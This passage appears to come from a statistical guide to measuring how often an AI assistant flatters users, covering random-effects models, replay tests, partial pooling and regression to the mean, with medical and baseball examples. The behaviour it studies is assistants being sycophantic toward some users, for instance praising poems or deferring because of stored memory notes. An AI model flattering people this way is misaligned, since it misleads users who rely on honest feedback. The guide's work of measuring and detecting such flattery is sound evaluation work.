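The best way to measure the average with 10,000 conversations is to take one from each of 10,000 users, which makes the design effect 1. But such data can't separate luck from real differences between users, as the earlier example of 200 reports from 1,000 people showed.

The proof is short. Let Y be one user's report, with 1 for sycophantic and 0 for not. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, Y² always equals Y, so the average of Y² is also μ. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

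variance of Y = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The total variance, μ(1 − μ), doesn't depend on ρ. As ρ rises, the between-user variance ρμ(1 − μ) grows and the luck variance (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) shrinks by the same amount. With an average of 20%, the total is 0.16 for any value of ρ.

No statistic can get around this. If the evaluator picks users at random and their reports are independent, each report is a yes with probability μ, and μ alone determines the probability of every possible set of reports. The data therefore can't distinguish between two explanations with the same μ, even with a million users. In *reference on unidentifiability of observation-level variance in Bernoulli variables?*, Bolker (2011) quotes the statistician Peter Dalgaard making the same point, that if the only outcomes are 0 and 1, giving p a distribution and averaging over it leaves the variance unchanged.

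Bolker adds that the extra variance can be measured if the observations fall into groups. For example, a company with one report per user could compare people who have the memory feature on with people who have it off. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second report sycophancy, and the samples are large, the groups really differ. The company still can't tell whether people within each group differ from one another.

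A second conversation from each user makes ρ measurable. If p is a user's underlying rate, the chance that both conversations are sycophantic is p², and the average of p² across users is μ² plus the between-user variance. If all 1,000 users had the same underlying rate of 20%, about 40 would have two sycophantic conversations. With the same average rate but a ρ of 0.1, about 56 would. This count typically varies by about six by chance, so a difference of 16 would usually be noticeable. The between-user variance is the share of users with two sycophantic conversations minus the square of the average rate, which here is 0.056 − 0.04 = 0.016.

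### What excess spread does not explain

All these methods detect whether a user's conversations resemble one another more than they resemble other users' conversations. One possible reason for this is that users have different underlying rates of the behavior. The estimate correctly measures real differences between users only if each user's conversations are independent given that user's underlying rate.

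In the earlier example of a memory feature, a user's conversations aren't independent. All users have an underlying rate of 20%, but one sycophantic conversation makes the user's next one more likely to be sycophantic. With ten conversations per user, the moment estimator would on average give a between-user variance of 0.0103, as if underlying rates had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. This dependence would affect the dispersion test in the same way.

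Bay and Yearick explain that the design-effect formula still holds in such cases if ρ stands for the average correlation over all pairs of a user's conversations. Here neighboring conversations have a correlation of 0.25 and distant ones almost none, so the average over ten conversations is 0.064. Over 100 conversations, where most pairs are far apart, it falls to 0.007. If users' underlying rates really differed, the average would be about the same in short and long records, so an evaluator with long records can check whether the average falls as more conversations are included.

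That check fails when the dependence doesn't fade. Zhou and colleagues note that a provider might save a model's first answer to a problem and return it for every later run. Every run would then give the same answer, and ρ would be close to 1 even if fresh answers would have varied a lot. They could not rule this out from their data. In a test with simulated users, a saved answer could make one unlucky draw look like a lasting difference between two people.

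Even when underlying rates differ, ρ does not show why. It would be 0.1 whether the flattered users ask leading questions, have revealing notes in their memory profiles or reach a different version of the service.

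## How can a difference be traced to the user, the prompts or the deployment?

Suppose Ana asks an assistant for feedback on her poems in nine out of ten conversations and for help debugging code in the rest, while Ben has the opposite mix. The assistant keeps no notes on either of them. It flatters in 30% of conversations about poems and 5% of conversations about code, whoever is asking. The underlying rate of flattery is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5% for Ana and 7.5% for Ben.

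The difference between Ana and Ben is real and will last as long as their habits do. If half of 1,000 users were like Ana and half were like Ben, the between-user variance would give a ρ of about 0.07. But the assistant treats all users alike, so a company that looked for a fault in how it handles individual users would find none.

Statisticians call this confounding, because the effect of the person is mixed up with the effect of the subject. Comparing Ana and Ben on the same subject removes it. Both have a rate of 30% on poems and 5% on code. This comparison is possible only because both of them ask about both subjects. If Ana asked only about poems and Ben only about code, no one could tell from their records whether the person or the subject made the difference. The same problem arises if Ben always uses his employer's version of the assistant and Ana always uses the public app.

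### A model with a term for each source

A logistic random-effects model estimates several sources of variation at once. It works with the logit of a probability p, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and 20% has a logit of −1.39. Logits can take any value, so adding effects together never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. For one answer, the model is

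logit(p) = β₀ + U + Q + D + W

Here p is the probability that the answer is sycophantic. The table explains the other symbols, with invented values for an answer to Ana about a poem:

| Term | What it stands for | Value | Probability after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Baseline for a typical user context, prompt and deployment | −1.39 | 20% |
| U | Effect of Ana's user context on every prompt | +0.80 | 36% |
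| Q | Effect of this prompt for every user | +0.50 | 48% |
| D | Effect of the deployment she is using | −1.00 | 25% |
| W | Extra effect of this context with this prompt | +0.70 | 40% |

W is the user-by-prompt interaction. For example, a stored note about harsh criticism might matter a lot when Ana submits a poem but not at all when she submits an arithmetic problem.

The model treats each U as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ(U). It treats the other three effects the same way, with standard deviations σ(Q), σ(D) and σ(W). Fitting the model means estimating β₀ and these four standard deviations. Sampling luck comes from the last step, in which the assistant produces a sycophantic answer with probability p.

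Suppose a typical user has a rate of 20%, σ(U) is 0.8, and the other effects are zero. A user one standard deviation above the typical user has a logit of −1.39 + 0.8 = −0.59, which is a rate of about 36%. A user one standard deviation below has a logit of −2.19, which is a rate of about 10%. Roughly two-thirds of users fall between those rates. The upper rate is further from 20% than the lower rate is, and this asymmetry raises the average across all users to about 23%.

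To express σ(U) as a share of total variance, the evaluator needs a variance for luck on the same scale. One can imagine that every answer has a hidden score, equal to its logit plus random noise, and is sycophantic if the score is above zero. The model's probabilities come out exactly right if the noise follows a logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The latent intraclass correlation is then

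0.8² / (0.8² + 3.29) = 0.64 / 3.93 ≈ 0.16

"Latent" means that ρ is measured on the scale of the hidden score. For the same users, the ordinary ρ, calculated from answers scored 0 or 1, is about 0.10. An evaluator who compared a latent ρ of 0.16 from one study with an ordinary ρ of 0.10 from another could mistake the difference in scale for a difference between two groups of users.

The scale also affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose Ana's context adds 0.8 to the logit for both poems and sums, which raises the rate from 20% to 36% on poems but only from 2% to about 4% on sums. In percentage points, this is an interaction, because the rate rises by 16 points on poems and about 2 on sums. On the logit scale, the effect is the same for both prompts, so W is zero.

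### Nested and crossed data

In conversation logs, prompts are usually nested within users, meaning each prompt comes from only one user. Nobody else sends Ana's exact request about her poem, so U and Q are hard to separate. Users can also be nested within deployments, as when everyone at Ben's company uses the assistant through the same system prompt. If Ben's colleagues all report bluntness, the reason could be the system prompt or something else they have in common.

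A crossed design combines every user context with every prompt. In *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum*, two tutors rated each group of students on each of four occasions. Tutors were nested within occasions, so the researchers could estimate how students' scores changed between occasions but could not tell whether particular tutors favored particular students. Detecting such favoritism would have required the same tutors to rate the same students repeatedly.

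Data can also be partly crossed. If a few employees use both the public app and the company's version, they link the two deployments, and the statistical model can use their data to estimate D. When nothing links two groups, software may still print an estimate, but that estimate comes from the statistical model's assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) checks for such gaps in public rankings of AI agents, where many combinations of AI model and supporting software are missing.

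The evaluator must also decide which effects to treat as random. A company that wants to know whether its public app flatters more than its business version is interested only in those two products, so it would give each one a fixed effect, estimated separately and not treated as a draw from a distribution. If 30 employers had each written a system prompt and the company wanted to predict the effect of the next employer's prompt, it would use a random effect. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, argue that the choice should depend on this kind of purpose, and they reject the common practice of basing it on a significance test.

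Much of this thinking comes from educational testing. A student's exam mark depends on the student, but also on the questions, the examiner and the day. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in 1972 to measure these sources together, and Robert Brennan wrote a standard text on it in 2001. Evaluators using the theory first state what they are measuring and what they want the result to generalize to. They then estimate the variance components and use them to predict how reliable other designs would be.

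Hardy and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. For a test with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MS)/s + σ²(e)/(ts)]

where σ²(M) is the variance between models, σ²(MT) and σ²(MS) are the variances of their interactions with tasks and scaffolds, and σ²(e) is the remaining variance. More tasks shrink the terms divided by t but leave σ²(MS)/s untouched. Each of the nine main benchmarks in the study had only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

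Reliability also depended on what was being ranked. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. Whether differences between deployments count as noise in Ana's case likewise depends on the question. A prediction of whether she will keep meeting flattery should take into account the deployment she uses. In a test of whether her stored context causes the flattery, differences between deployments are noise, and thousands of prompts on one deployment would not show what her context does on another.

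### Why an interaction needs repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator runs each of Ana's and Ben's contexts once with a poem and once with a piece of code. The assistant flatters Ana only about the poem and Ben only about the code. If each of the four runs had a 50% chance of flattery, luck alone would produce this apparent interaction between context and task, or its reverse, one time in eight.

Replicates are repeated runs of the same combination of user context, prompt and setup, so any difference between them must be luck. To tell whether differences between combinations are real, the evaluator can check whether they are larger than the differences between replicates. In 20 runs of each combination, the assistant might flatter Ana 15 times about the poem and four times about the code, and Ben five times about the poem and 16 times about the code. Luck would almost never produce so strong a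 pattern if the chance of flattery were 50% in all four combinations.

Araujo and colleagues consider a medical trial in which n patients each go through k cycles, taking both treatments in every cycle. They count n(k − 1) independent comparisons for estimating the noise in patients' responses. A trial with 12 patients and three cycles has 24, but a trial with one cycle has none, however many patients take part. By the same reasoning, a test of 20 contexts on 15 prompts has 600 comparisons if each combination runs three times and none if each runs once.

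Hardy and colleagues had few repeated runs of the same task, model and scaffold, so their estimate of the interaction among the three also included chance variation, and they could not separate the two. Hardy and Kim (2026) had the same limitation in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, where 16 models rated transcripts of school lessons under several prompts. They could still estimate the simpler effects, and found that the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting which classes learned more.

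What an evaluator has to repeat depends on how specific the claim is. To show that Ana's context matters more for poems in general, the evaluator can use ten different poems once each, because each counts as a repeat of "a poem". To show this for one particular poem, the evaluator has to run that poem several times.

The medical statistician Stephen Senn has long made a parallel argument about personalized medicine. In *Individual therapy*, he pointed out that researchers did not know how much of the variation in patients' responses was genetic, because they rarely ran trials that could identify a patient-by-treatment interaction. When a patient improves on a drug, the drug may work for that patient, or the patient may have had a good month. Comparing the drug with a placebo once in each patient does not distinguish these explanations. Only a repeated crossover trial, in which each patient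 takes both treatments more than once, can show whether the same patients benefit each time.

The Genetic Literacy Project's *The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018) excerpts one of Senn's examples, in which 71 patients took two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher one. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if response is a fixed trait, since a higher dose should work at least as well. Senn explains that response varies from occasion to occasion. Patients were still somewhat consistent, because only about 13 would have responded to both doses if the two responses had been unrelated. But some patients may have tended to improve whatever they took, which would be an effect of the patient and not of the patient's reaction to the drug.

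Replication can also confirm that people respond differently. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, each patient took four blood pressure drugs, one at a time, and repeated two of them. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment* reports that responses differed substantially between patients, and estimates that giving each patient their own best drug would lower blood pressure by 4.4 mm Hg more than a fixed choice.

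*Response heterogeneity* (2018) explains that such trials are rare because they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical. They also assume that one treatment wears off before the next begins, which may not be true of psychotherapy. A language model is much easier to test, because an evaluator can restore exactly the same starting text before every run.

### The replay test

A replay test is the equivalent of a repeated crossover trial for an AI assistant. The evaluator collects user contexts from consenting people, writes a fixed set of prompts and chooses one deployment. The assistant answers every prompt several times with each user's context. Researchers have run such a test with 38 people's contexts.

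Each run has to start from the original context, with memory updates switched off, or an early answer could influence later ones. The system must generate a fresh answer for each run instead of returning a saved one. Running the combinations in random order prevents a change in the service from affecting one user's runs more than another's. Graders should not know which context produced each answer. It also helps to include an empty context, which shows whether stored information raises sycophancy for everyone or only for some users.

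Because the prompts and the deployment are the same for every user, neither can explain a difference between contexts. The variance of U measures the effect of the stored text across all the prompts, and the variance of W measures how much that effect depends on the prompt. If results hardly differ between replayed contexts but differ widely in the same users' own records, the cause must be something the test held constant or left out.

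In this test, Ana doesn't choose the subject or the wording, and she can't push back when she dislikes an answer. If she normally ends her requests with "This is good, right?", the test removes what may be the main cause of the flattery she gets. It also removes any special treatment of her account, such as routing to older machines. Nor does the test show which part of a context matters. To find out, the evaluator would have to delete one part at a time, perhaps the note about harsh criticism, and run the prompts again.

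To measure the effect of users' own prompts, an evaluator can swap those too. The rates below are invented, and assume enough runs for luck to be negligible:

| | Ana's context | Ben's context |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's prompts | 40% | 32% |
| Ben's prompts | 14% | 10% |

In normal use, Ana meets sycophancy in 40% of her conversations and Ben in 10% of his. Replacing Ana's prompts with Ben's lowers the logit of the sycophancy rate by about 1.4 in either context. Replacing Ana's context with Ben's lowers it by only about 0.37 with either set of prompts, so there is almost no interaction. About four-fifths of the difference on the logit scale therefore comes from what they ask and how they ask it. An evaluator who tested only the contexts would have found only the smaller effect.

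Evaluators can also swap deployments this way. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports a test that ran the same prompts repeatedly in different modalities and search settings. The researchers analyzed the yes-or-no results with a logistic model that gave each prompt its own random effect, so that a hard prompt did not count against the setting it ran in. The same method could compare an employer's system prompt with the public app's, but it would require access to both, which an outside evaluator may not have.

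### Sessions and dates

In real logs, a difference that seems to come from the user may come from a single session (one continuous conversation). Answers within a session build on one another, so counting answers instead of conversations may greatly overstate how much is known about each user. *To infinity and beyond* (Senn, 2019) describes such data as rich in data points but poor in information.

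In an extreme case, each session has a 20% chance of being flattering throughout and otherwise contains no flattery. Every user has the same odds and has five sessions of ten answers each. If the 50 answers were independent, users' observed rates of flattery would have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Because the answers in a session are either all flattering or all not, the standard deviation is 17.9 points. An evaluator who ignored sessions would estimate a ρ of about 0.18 even though the users do not differ.

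Adding a random effect for each session, nested within its user, corrects this if most users have at least two sessions. The statistical model can then compare the variation among one user's sessions with the variation between users. A replay test avoids the problem by starting a new session for every run.

Changes over time can also look like differences between people. Suppose an update raises the rate of sycophancy from 10% to 30% for everyone. If eight of Ana's ten conversations took place after the update and only two of Ben's ten did, her underlying rate across those conversations is 26% and his is 14%. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* had a similar problem because blood pressure varies with the seasons. The study randomized the order of the drugs and repeated some of them to separate each drug's effect from that of the period in which a patient took it.

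An evaluator working with logs can add a term for the date or software version. This works well if many users were active both before and after each change. Otherwise date and user are confounded, just as poems and code were for Ana and Ben. An evaluator running new tests can repeat a few standard combinations at the start and end to check whether the service changed in between.

### What HiBayES and NIST recommend

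Two government bodies have recently promoted models of this kind for testing AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, published a method and free software, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *HiBayES* recommends analyzing individual passes and failures instead of averaging them first, and including a term for every level at which results cluster. Its models are Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values seem plausible, and updates it with the data. Estimates for small groups move toward the overall average, and the software gives an interval for each level.

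In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most tested reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance was halfway between the two accuracies, with a wide interval. Pooling conversation logs similarly gives more weight to the heaviest users. Whether to correct for this depends on whether the evaluator wants to describe a typical user or a typical conversation.

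In another example, four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test set for AI agents, about ten times at various settings. On most tasks, they either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial model. Some combinations of user context and prompt may be just as predictable, so an average flattery rate of 20% could include a few prompts on which the assistant flatters a particular user every time.

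A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared HiBayES with three simpler methods. The methods that ignored the grouping of results gave biased estimates, which could make two models appear to differ when they did not. A method that resampled whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. HiBayES estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior also keeps estimates steady.

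In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would be risky for comparing users. If Ana had only three conversations, her interval would be very wide and could easily contain Ben's even if their underlying rates were far apart. Someone applying the rule would then mistake a short record for evidence that the two users have the same experience.

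Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for similar models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US standards agency NIST. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. This is like the difference between describing only the 1,000 users and describing the population they came from.

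Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Random-effects models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models differed clearly on the fixed set of questions but not once the analysis allowed for the choice of questions. NIST also describes two groups of questions on which several language models averaged about 83%. Results on word problems about tables varied more from question to question, and less when a question was repeated, than results on formal logic problems. If questions take the place of users, the table problems therefore have the higher ρ.

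NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they want to measure and to disclose their statistical model and its assumptions. It does not recommend one formula for every evaluation, and it acknowledges that random-effects models need more assumptions than simple averages.

### Where these models can go wrong

Like the beta curve, the normal distribution is only an assumption about the shape of the differences. If one user in ten had a serious problem with flattery and the rest had none, a statistical model based on it would underestimate how badly the affected users fare. Applying the model to ordinary logs also requires assuming that user effects are unrelated to the prompts people choose. That assumption fails if the people who ask for praise also have memory profiles that elicit it. A crossed test avoids this second problem by using the same prompts in every context.

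A few unusual groups can dominate a variance estimate. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, in eight languages and from three providers. Software scored each answer as positive, neutral or negative. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in these scores, but only 5.1% when Żatuchin left out English. Leaving out any other language hardly changed the result. The software had scored 36% of the English answers as negative, compared with 0.7% of the answers in other languages.

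The English answers may really have been more negative, or the software may have judged English differently. Of the eight languages, only English was in the software's sentiment training data. The variance estimate can't distinguish these explanations, and a study of users would have the same problem if an LLM judge misread one person's style. Also, 92% of the scores were exactly zero, which is far from the normal distribution the analysis assumed.

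A variance estimated from only a few groups is also very uncertain. Even if an evaluator knew the effects of three deployments perfectly, the 95% interval for σ(D) across all similar deployments would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With 20 deployments, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. With two or three deployments, it is usually better to compare them directly as fixed effects and make no claim about others.

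When real differences are small or data are few, the best-fitting variance is often exactly zero, the lowest value the model allows. This result, like a negative moment estimate, does not show that users are identical. Software often warns that the estimate has reached a boundary, as it did in Żatuchin's analysis, and the usual error bars are then unreliable. A Bayesian model averages over many possible values, all of them positive, so its estimate of σ(U) is never exactly zero. A positive estimate is therefore not evidence that users differ, and the evaluator has to check whether values close to zero remain plausible.

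The prior matters most when there are few users. Luettgau and colleagues answer the complaint that priors are subjective by noting that they are stated openly, so others can criticize them. They recommend using mild priors and checking what a prior implies before using any data. In their coding and reasoning example, the prior for differences between subjects gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation is below 0.2 on the logit scale. With thousands of answers, the data could override it for each subject. Someone who used the same prior for σ(U) would be assuming that if a typical user has a rate of 20%, a user one standard deviation higher almost certainly has a rate below 24%. If the true σ(U) were 0.8, that user's rate would be 36%, and a study with few users could miss most of the difference. Refitting the model with a wider prior would show how much of the result came from the data.

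## What does one user's record say about that user?

If a user encountered sycophancy in six of ten conversations, 60% is usually too high an estimate of that user's underlying rate. When most users have much lower rates, a record this bad is more likely to come from someone with a moderate rate and some bad luck than from someone whose rate is 60%.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates each user's rate by drawing the observed rate toward the overall average, more strongly when the user has few conversations. The beta-binomial model gives a simple formula for this. A beta distribution gives each possible rate p a weight proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. Each sycophantic conversation multiplies that weight by p, and each other conversation multiplies it by 1 − p. After k sycophantic conversations out of n, the result is another beta distribution, with parameters α + k and β + n − k,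 and its average is

estimated rate = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

In the earlier example with an average of 20% and a ρ of 0.1, α was 1.8 and β was 7.2. The formula works as if every user began with nine extra conversations, 1.8 of them sycophantic. A user with six sycophantic conversations out of ten therefore has an estimated rate of (1.8 + 6)/19, or 41%, and a user with none out of ten has an estimated rate of 1.8/19, or about 9%.

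A user with a rate of 60% is about seven times as likely to get six out of ten as a user with a rate of 30%. But under this beta distribution, rates near 30% are about 18 times as common as rates near 60%, so the estimate is 41% rather than 60%.

| Record | Observed rate | Estimate if ρ = 0.1 | 95% interval if ρ = 0.1 | Estimate if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 9% | 1% to 26% | 18% |
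| 6 of 10 | 60% | 41% | 21% to 63% | 24% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 2% | 0% to 5% | 10% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 57% | 47% to 66% | 40% |

The intervals for ten conversations are wide and overlap, so there is some doubt about which user has the higher rate, even though their records are very different. The user with six out of ten has about a one-in-five chance of having an underlying rate above 50%. That may justify a closer look, but it is weak grounds for telling the user that the assistant usually flatters them.

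The same estimate can be written as μ + w(r − μ), where r is the observed rate, μ is the overall average and w = n/(n + α + β). With a ρ of 0.1, w is 53% for ten conversations and 92% for 100. In the earlier calculation, these were the shares of the variance in observed rates that came from real differences between users. Wainer calls this Kelley's equation and counts it among the equations that are dangerous to people who don't know them.

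When ρ is near zero, a user's estimate depends almost entirely on other users' records. At exactly zero, every user's estimate is 20%, whatever their record. The last row of the table shows the danger of assuming too small a ρ. If ρ really were 0.01, almost no user would have 60 sycophantic conversations out of 100, so an evaluator who finds such a user should doubt the assumed ρ before accepting the estimate of 40%.

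The intervals are also calculated as if α and β were known. The evaluator has to estimate them from the other users, so when there are few users, the intervals are too narrow.

### Batting averages and Stein's result

The best-known test of this idea is in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). Efron and Morris took 18 baseball players' batting averages (the share of attempts that produced a hit) after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season, and predicted each player's average for the rest of the season in two ways. The first repeated the player's early average. The second, pooling, moved it 79% of the way toward the average of all 18. On the scale they used, pooling cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, and it was more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

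The data determined the 79%. For k players, the rule is

estimate = x̄ + [1 − (k − 3)/V] × (x − x̄)

where x is a player's early result, x̄ is the average of all the players' results, and V is the sum of squared distances from x̄, divided by the variance that luck gives one result. V plays the same role as X² in the dispersion test. Luck alone would give about 17 for 18 players, and the actual value was about 19. The players' early results therefore differed hardly more than luck would make them differ, and the rule pulled them strongly together.

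Charles Stein and Willard James published the original version of the rule in 1961. They proved that, whatever the true values are, using the rule to pull three or more independent, normally distributed measurements with equal variances toward any fixed guess gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone. Pulling them toward their own average, as Efron and Morris did, requires at least four measurements for the same guarantee.

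The guarantee covers only the total error across players. With 18 players, pooling can make the expected squared error for one of them up to 4.6 times as large. Roberto Clemente had hit 40.0% early in the season, and pooling lowered his prediction to 29.0%. He hit 34.6% over the rest of the season, so the pooled prediction was slightly worse than his early average.

James and Stein's proof holds even if the quantities have nothing in common. But an evaluator who treats 41% as the best estimate for one particular user must assume exchangeability, meaning that nothing known beforehand gives a reason to expect a higher rate from one user than from another. The assumption failed for Clemente because Efron and Morris knew from other seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. They included him to make the test harder.

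Tests on newer data also favor pooling on average. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimated four language models' accuracy on each topic from small samples of large sets of test questions, then compared the estimates with accuracy on the full sets. Pooled estimates had about 30% less squared error than separate averages for each topic, and their intervals were about 20% narrower. Most of these intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time, though the target was 95%. On one set of text-generation tasks, however, the separate averages were more accurate.

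Pooling can work with only a few groups. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) tested it in simulations of online experiments that each compared several versions of a product. Pooling improved accuracy with as few as three versions, and ten versions gave almost the full gain. It improved the estimates for about 90% of individual versions.

### Why a bad week is usually followed by a better one

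Suppose a company looks for users who encountered sycophancy in at least half of their ten conversations last week. With a ρ of 0.1, about 96 of 1,000 users qualify, and their average observed rate is 57%. The company sends them advice on how to ask for honest feedback. Even if the advice has no effect, their average rate falls to about 39% the following week.

This is regression to the mean. The users the company chose had high rates in the first week partly because their underlying rates are high and partly because of bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next week. They averaged 5.7 sycophantic conversations, so the formula predicts a rate of (1.8 + 5.7)/19 for the next week. If everyone had the same underlying rate of 20%, the fall would be steeper, from 52% to 20%. The rate for the 220 users who saw no sycophancy in the first week rises to about 9%, and a harmless update could be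 mistaken for the cause.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) describes the same problem in programs for high-risk patients. These programs often select people for an extreme measurement, and such people tend to have less extreme values later even without treatment. Linden found that evaluators rarely estimate how much of an improvement comes from regression to the mean.

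A program in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the error can be. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited people who had been hospitalized repeatedly and helped them arrange care and benefits. The program became famous, and other cities copied it. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the program or to usual care. In the program group, the hospital admission rate fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrollment and the six months after, but it fell by a similar amount in the usual-care group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program's patients were back in the hospital, compared with 61.7% of the others. The trial could not rule out that the program reduced readmissions by up to about six points, but the program clearly did not cause the 38-point fall.

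A company can do the same by sending its advice to a random half of the 96 users and comparing the halves. If it can't withhold the advice from anyone, it can select users based on one week's conversations, measure their starting rate the next week, and send the advice afterward. That way, the bad luck that got them selected doesn't inflate the starting rate. But this method can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of an update released in the same week.

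### Rankings and searches through subgroups

Luck also distorts comparisons between groups of very different sizes, as it did with the rural counties on the kidney cancer map. If an AI company ranks its business customers by observed rate, those with few conversations will tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the list. An analyst might then try to explain why small businesses get such good or bad service.

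Education reformers made this mistake with schools. Small schools were unusually common among the best performers, so large foundations paid to break up big ones. Wainer and a colleague examined reading scores at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the top 50 schools were among the smallest 3%, four times their share, but so were nine of the bottom 50. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found a similar pattern in the death rates behind a newspaper report that named the English hospital organizations with the highest and lowest rates. Across all 152 organizations, death rates varied as one would expect if luck affected small ones most.

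Partial pooling can change the order of such a ranking. With a ρ of 0.1, a user with two sycophantic conversations out of three has an estimated rate of 32%, while one with 45 out of 100 has an estimated rate of 43%, although the first user's observed rate is higher. Efron and Morris found the same effect in rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate, 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, also had the least certain figure. Pooling reduced that excess to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. Analysts of drug-safety reports shrink their figures for the same reason.

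Searching through many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator compares 20 groups of users with the average, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if no group really differs. The group that stands out will also seem to have a larger problem than it does, because it stands out partly by chance. A common remedy is to make each test stricter. A 0.25% false-alarm rate for each of the 20 tests keeps the overall chance below 5%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect.

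Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel model, which estimates all the groups together, needs no such correction. If the groups differ little, the model pulls even the most extreme estimates close to the average. But this protection depends on the model's assumptions and covers only the comparisons inside the model. An evaluator who fits separate models for languages, countries and age groups, then reports only the most striking result, is still favoring results exaggerated by chance.

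Medical researchers have the same choice when they check whether a drug works equally well in, say, 10 to 30 subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes one-way models, which divide the patients one way at a time, from global models, which include all the subgroups together. A global model is useful for a company with overlapping groups because it can estimate the effect of language while allowing for country and age.

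### Can pooling hide a badly served group?

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 users write in a language in which the assistant flatters people in 60% of conversations. Each has ten conversations, and partial pooling lowers their estimates to an average of 41%. No single user's record is long enough to show that this estimate is too low. Together, the 20 users have 200 conversations, about 120 of them sycophantic, which is plenty of evidence that their rate is far above 41%.

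The US government website Hospital Compare had a similar problem when it published estimated death rates for heart attack patients at each hospital. Its statistical model pulled the estimates for small hospitals strongly toward the national average. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, fitted the same kind of model to two years of records and tested it on the next six months. At the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients, it predicted that 23.1% of patients would die, but 28.3% did. Among similar patients at the busiest hospitals, 19.8% died. The model made dangerous hospitals look nearly average because it assumed that a hospital's death rate was unrelated to its size.

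George and colleagues addressed this by pooling each hospital with others like it. When they let the average depend on how many heart attacks a hospital treated, the prediction for the small hospitals rose to 28.4%. An evaluator can likewise include each user's language in the model, so that the 20 users' estimates move toward the average for their own language. George and colleagues also recommend the check they used, which is to add up the individual predictions for a whole group and compare the total with new data. In 200 new conversations from the 20 users, the original model would predict 82 sycophantic ones, and the evaluator would find about 120.

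This works only if someone has thought of language as a possible cause and recorded it. For groups that nobody has identified, the evaluator can change the assumed distribution of underlying rates. George and colleagues suggest flexible distributions that can form clusters, or heavier-tailed ones, which allow more extreme values than the normal distribution and so move outlying estimates less toward the average. The choice can change a user's estimate substantially. If one user in ten has an underlying rate of 58% and the rest have 16%, as in the earlier example, a user with six sycophantic conversations out of ten almost certainly belongs to the 58% group, and the estimate for that user is 55% instead of 41%.

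Efron and Morris used a simpler safeguard, which limits how far pooling can move any one estimate. With one such limit, the prediction for Clemente was 35.1%, close to the 34.6% he went on to hit. The total error for all 18 players rose only slightly, from 5.0 to about 5.8.

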